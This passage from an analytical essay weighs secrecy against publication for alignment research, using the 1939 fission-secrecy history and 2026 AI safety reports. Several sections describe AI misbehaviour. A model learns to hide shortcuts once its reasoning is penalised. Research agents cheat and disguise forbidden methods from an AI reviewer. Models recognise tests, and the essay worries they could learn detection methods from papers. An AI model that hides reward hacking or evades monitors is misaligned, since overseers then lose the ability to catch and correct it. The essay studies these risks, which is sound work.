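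But suppose AGI also needs data centres that won't be ready until year seven. If X is published now, Y will be finished four years before AGI. Waiting to publish would cut that to one year without delaying AGI. Byrnes argues in the same post that conceptual research can take years however many people join it, and that researchers will be short of time as AGI approaches. Both points make it riskier to postpone Y. His rule is safest when Y is quick, or when whoever found X can work on Y privately.

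### Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

Conjecture's dispute with Christiano over chain-of-thought prompting was partly about who already knew about it. Conjecture believed that the technique had stayed within a small circle around the game AI Dungeon for a few years, and that models became significantly more capable once companies trained them to use it.

Christiano doubted that the idea came from AI Dungeon. He said that people at the leading companies had discussed it many times, and estimated that any delay would have almost no effect on AI timelines. He also asked where the large gain from training was supposed to be, since ChatGPT and the leading coding models of the time didn't rely on it.

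If Christiano is right about what the companies knew, the gamers' obscurity kept nothing secret from them. His other objection looks weaker now, because chain of thought turned out to matter a great deal once companies trained models to do it well. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It was much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. This doesn't show that earlier publicity would have led to o1 sooner, because the training also needed capable models to start from.

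When OpenAI previewed o1, it didn't publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several mathematics and programming tests, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI's Mark Chen acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The method had stayed out of public view for about four months.

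OpenAI had kept the secret for longer than that, since it must have developed the method before releasing the model. Competitors also learned from the release that the approach worked, which drew more of them towards it. In the model above, a successful product raises both N and r. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, so rediscovery may not explain all of R1's success. One case can't establish a typical delay, because we don't see the methods that nobody has rediscovered.

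### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle that strikes one atom releases particles that strike others. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), nobody else concentrated on the problem for over five years. Szilard put his ideas in a secret British patent, and leading British physicists thought them unworkable. The idea needed little protection until the end of 1938, when researchers discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Within weeks, it was obvious to Enrico Fermi and others that fission might lead to a chain reaction.

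The next question was whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls proposing that nobody publish if the answer was yes. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

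By then Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep it quiet. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but agreed to accept a majority decision. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also thought that if the Americans kept silent, Joliot would have to give in, since they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs.

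At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to help, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but went along with the plan.

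Joliot refused in early April. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, attributes his refusal to a letter published in *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who had access to the cables, found that the French had objected to an American press report about the Washington group's work. They also disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing funds for nuclear power if others published first. They thought that papers circulating privately in several countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

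The agreement collapsed, and on 22 April *Nature* published the French group's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain George Thomson warned his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries.

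American physicists finally stopped publishing on fission in 1940. Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on the subject, which he circulated to a small committee. He expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. Smyth called this voluntary system very successful.

### What the halt kept from other countries

Some of the physicists' secrets did not last long. Weart found that between June 1939 and February 1940, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Hiding that conclusion from any of these countries would have delayed its scientists by months at most.

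Weart credits each of three other unpublished discoveries, all from spring 1940, to a single country. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But Smyth records that Cockcroft suggested investigating plutonium in a letter that December, seven months later.

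In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, reached a figure of ten kilograms before Germany invaded in June 1941. They started from a method that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. German physicists never worked out the answer as clearly, and Holloway suggests that Werner Heisenberg may not have made the effort. The secret thus lasted about a year in the Soviet Union, where capable people were looking for the answer, and until the end of the war in Germany, where they weren't looking hard enough.

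The remaining discovery was that carbon could serve as a moderator. Fermi's measurements in 1940 suggested that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, and his colleague George Pegram asked him to withhold the figure. Weart thought that withholding it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded in January 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and Germany relied instead on heavy water, which it never had enough of.

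Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different explanation. Bothe's graphite contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. By their corrected figures, it captured neutrons almost twice as readily as the best American graphite. Heating could remove many impurities but not boron, so manufacturers had to start with unusually pure petroleum coke. German imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (EPJ H, 2025) adds that tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi too, and that the Americans found their purest source, in Pennsylvania, later that year.

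Bothe could have learned from Fermi's figure that impurities had distorted his measurement. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, detected the boron several months after Bothe's experiment, but Bothe apparently never heard of it directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe would have come very close to the American figure. But neither Fermi's figure nor Hanle's result would have given him purer graphite. Withholding the figure therefore probably denied Germany less than Weart believed.

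### How Flerov noticed the silence

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had stopped appearing. According to the Linda Hall Library, he could find none from England, the United States or Germany in two years, and inferred that those countries were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

His inference was right, but it may not have changed anything. The museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995) doubts that the letter alone would have been enough, because Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report saying that a bomb was feasible. That September, after further intelligence about German work, Stalin ordered research to begin.

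Flerov could notice the silence because physicists had already published so much about fission. An alignment group that suddenly stops writing about a promising method takes the same risk, whereas withholding an idea in a field nobody has written about leaves no gap to notice. Conjecture's ban on revealing even an interest in certain methods protects against this kind of hint only if staff follow it before they discuss a method in public.

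### Careless holders and larger circles

Joliot's refusal is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious person with an idea decides for everyone. A vote would reduce the danger.

Suppose five people know an idea that would do harm if published, and each independently has a 16% chance of thinking it safe. If each person who thinks it safe publishes it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. If they had to follow a majority vote, as Fermi was willing to do, the chance of publication would be only 3%.

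The holders of an idea can vote on whether to publish it only if they know about one another. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the first step towards the plutonium that Turner had written about. They hadn't seen the connection with fission, and they couldn't have learned it from Turner because his paper was secret. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped win support for Breit's committee, which could at least compare papers from different laboratories.

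Leaks add to the risk from rediscovery. If m people know a secret and each leaks it at a rate of p per year, the expected wait falls to 1/(Nr + mp). The table uses the two cases from the start of this section and assumes, for illustration, that p is 0.5% a year.

| People who know the secret | Wait if 300 outsiders are looking | Wait if 30,000 are looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 years | 5.2 weeks |
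| 50 | 2.9 years | 5.1 weeks |
| 500 | 4.6 months | 4.2 weeks |

Telling 50 colleagues about an idea gives up little if outsiders will soon find it anyway, but if secrecy could protect the idea for years, sharing it with a network of several hundred people, such as the one Soares proposed, would remove most of that protection. A few hundred alignment researchers may well be more discreet than assumed in the table, but a single spy can leak the idea however discreet everyone else is. The British report of July 1941 had reached Moscow by October. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected a trap, and the Soviet government did nothing with the report for months.

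## Whether alignment results must reach the companies that build AI

Alignment results make AI safer only when somebody applies them to an AI system, just as the Soviet Union gained nothing from the British report until its government acted on it. Anyone who withholds the results from the companies that build AI needs another way to get them used.

Withheld alignment research could still be useful if the alignment community builds the AI itself, or if it finishes a complete solution in private and hands it to a developer shortly before AGI. But developers may instead make their systems safer gradually, using whatever methods they know at the time, and methods withheld from them would not help.

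### Building the AI or handing over a solution

Wentworth expects the people who solve alignment to build the AI, because anyone who understands intelligence well enough to align an AI could easily build AGI too. Such a team wouldn't have to persuade a company or a government to use its solution.

A commenter replied that the team would still need money and staff, since a leading company might spend billions of dollars on training. Wentworth thought the alignment community might have billions within a few years, and that the link between spending and performance might have changed by then. The gap is still enormous. A year's alignment funding, even at the top estimate of $400 million, would cover less than four days of Anthropic's recent compute spending. A theory that made AGI hundreds of times cheaper would close the gap, but the team would then have to keep an extremely dangerous capabilities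 secret while hiring engineers and renting chips.

The same commenter feared that the public, rival companies and governments would all turn against a group they knew was building AGI alone. The group would therefore have to hide its purpose as well as its methods, but the commenter thought it was too late for that because people had already discussed such plans openly.

People worried about safety have built frontier AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company now employs thousands of people and competes to build the most capable models. Anthropic can use its alignment researchers' results, but it is part of the capabilities community Leake wants to keep results from.

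Leake's test compares only how soon alignment and capabilities researchers finish. That is enough if the alignment community builds the AI, or if a developer can adopt its solution at once, but adoption may take time. Suppose alignment takes nine years and AGI ten. If alignment researchers publish as they go, the developer has tested most of the solution by year nine and needs only six more months, so it finishes six months before AGI. If the developer first sees the solution in year nine and needs 18 months, it finishes six months too late. Secrecy would then have to delay AGI by at least six months to make up for the late start, even if it didn't slow alignment research.

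Some of the danger may also come before AGI. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that risks losing control of its AI throughout an 18-month period of rapid progress. Safety knowledge reduces only the danger still to come, so it is worth more early on. Suppose, for example, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% a month and a safety method halves it. Over 18 months the risk is 60% without the method, 54% if the company adopts it after a year, and 37% if it is used from the start. In Gan's model the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, so adopting the method late would lose less of its benefit than in this example.

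A developer may also ignore or be unable to use what outsiders give it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* predicts that alignment researchers cut off from the companies will do worse work, because they will lack compute, practical know-how and the latest systems, and that the people building those systems will have no interest in reading the results. Byrnes doubts that alignment research has much need for cutting-edge models. He may be right about theory, but someone still has to adapt the theory to a real system. MIRI's closed programme looked for foundations that didn't depend on gradient descent, so a company would have had to rebuild much of its AI to use them.

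Outside researchers may have little time left to get alignment results to the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how companies are passing AI research to AI agents, including reviewing results and making decisions. According to the report, the companies expect to finish in 2027 or 2028. After that, a company might have nobody who understands its systems well enough to judge whether to adopt an outside group's solution.

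### Alignment researchers inside the companies

In 2026 developers mostly apply partial methods as they go, as Christiano, Gleave and most other critics of secrecy assume. Many of the people who invent these methods already work for the developers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts 14% of technical safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Replacing its company figures with Olson's raises the share to about 42%.

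These researchers can do experiments that outsiders can't. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a team at Google took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, and trained them to imitate example answers. The resulting models scored very close to the finished ones on safety tests, even though the finished ones had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which thought it important to tell other safety researchers but warned that it might not hold for other models.

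As with RLHF at OpenAI, keeping the finding in-house would have hidden it mainly from rival companies and outside alignment researchers. The leading company doesn't delay the first AGI by withholding such a result, unless rivals would have used the result to overtake that company. Secrecy might give the leader more time to be careful, as Byrnes suggested for DeepMind, but the leader would have to choose to use the time that way.

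When one company keeps an alignment method to itself, its rivals' systems stay less safe. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one of them finds a method that halves its own risk. The chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe falls from 34% to 31% if only that company uses the method, and to 19% if all four do. Publishing could still be a mistake if the method also made their AI much more capable. If it adds little to capabilities, keeping it within one company wastes most of its value.

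### What Google and Anthropic disclosed

Google published a result of this kind in October 2026. Companies read their models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Google had accidentally let this reasoning influence a penalty meant to stop a model taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. The model could then avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by not mentioning it.

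To measure the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

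*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gave the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies need the same warning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least its second separate incident of this kind. One small run can't show how much damage the error does in a large model, but the finding gives every developer a reason to check for it. The finding seems unlikely to help anyone build a more capable system, so it should pass even Leake's test.

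Anthropic showed METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In November, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

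Most of this was probably information about capabilities, so Anthropic was doing roughly what Soares had asked capabilities researchers to do. Alignment researchers lost evidence about how much time they have, but no safety techniques. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

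Letting others read the redacted evidence might have been useful, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also bears on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in the company's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed that threshold. Keeping secrets from competitors is also good for business, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's stated concern for safety affected what it removed.

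Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. An outsider can perhaps judge how well a company controls its agents without learning much about how to train better ones, but judging how fast the company's research is going requires the information that a competitor would want.

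### AI agents as alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers are now AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study with Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to work on in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing each for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They shared their code and results on a forum.

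For each safety test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so they couldn't do well by greatly improving one score and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

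The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The human ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

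The comparison favored the agents. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was partly due to luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, and each cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

The study also contains some of the only direct evidence on how secrecy affects AI agents that do research. In tests on flattery, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Removing the literature survey lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. These relative losses of 27% and 30% are close to the loss Williams found in genetics. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two complete setups, which scored 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about six points, as much as the agents lost when they couldn't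 read one another's results.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Only someone with access to an unfinished Claude model could have run this experiment. It is also a clear example of a developer applying partial methods during development.

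In all ten failures, the agents had tests that measured whether they were succeeding, but much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A developer might then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Publishing the work would let people with different assumptions look for errors, though it wouldn't help if everyone shared a blind spot.

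Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might do better.

### Computing power and who gets it

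If agents can do alignment research, the number of human researchers matters less than how much computing power they have. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, or about 50 for every person in the 2025 count of technical safety staff. An agent isn't equal to a person, but one company can clearly add more research capacity in a few months than the alignment community has added in years.

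Outside groups can rent agents too. At $4 an hour, $400 million a year would pay for about 11,400 agents working around the clock, well under half of Anthropic's number. Spending the money this way would leave nothing for people or for the chips needed for experiments. If Anthropic assigned just 5% of its agents to alignment, it would have 1,500 working on it.

How a company divides its computing power may therefore affect the relative speed of safety and capabilities research more than its publication policy does. Gan's example company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumptions, as is the rule that the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute. Under that rule, moving five percentage points from capabilities to safety would slow capabilities research by about 5%. It would also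 double the compute for safety research, which would speed up that research by 41% if the same rule applied.

Perfect secrecy would do much less. Assuming ten capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher and Christiano's guess about spillover, it would slow capabilities research by only about 1% and probably slow alignment research by more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an alignment researcher can decide alone not to publish but can't reassign a company's chips. But it suggests that people inside a company should argue harder about compute than about publication.

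The extra compute could also be taken from serving customers, which would leave the pace of capabilities research unchanged. Gan finds that which source is cheaper depends partly on how much compute already goes to customers. According to its accounts for 2026, one company devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, capabilities research is the cheaper source in the model.

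OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year. Gan also cites a proposal by Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company kept such a promise. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and a company could meet a target by relabelling capabilities work as safety.

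### Alignment papers as training data

Published alignment research also ends up in the training data of AI systems. Anthropic noticed this when an early version of Claude 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of its experiments on deceptive models. The model seemed to treat the company as having been involved in its training.

One sceptic objected that although training on alignment papers might make models better at alignment research, this matters only if they do such research. That objection is weaker now that agents like those of Chen and colleagues exist. But the literature survey helped those agents while they were working, so they may not need to be trained on the papers. A trusted group could give its own agents a private library and get much of the same benefit.

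The main worry is that models will learn how people try to catch them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. They add that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model trained on descriptions of the latest detection methods might be even harder to catch. Jones Foods shows that models absorb details of safety experiments, but not that they use them to hide anything.

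Even if an AI able to take over the world wouldn't need alignment papers, one commenter saw more danger at an earlier stage, when an AI might be able to interfere with its own training but not foresee the consequences. It could misunderstand its own values, as people do, and make the mistake permanent. It's unclear whether reading alignment papers would make such an AI more careful or just better at interfering.

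Authors can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a document for exclusion from training. But the string only works if developers choose to respect it, and people also discuss important papers in posts, articles and other papers that don't include it. Publishing how a test works while keeping the questions secret is easier. Chen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They released their code but used the operating system to stop the agents from accessing one set of test data.

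The case for this kind of secrecy, like Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to keep some tests in reserve, doesn't depend on the number of capabilities researchers. But somebody has to run the test on each new model before its release, and usually only the developer can do that or give someone else access.
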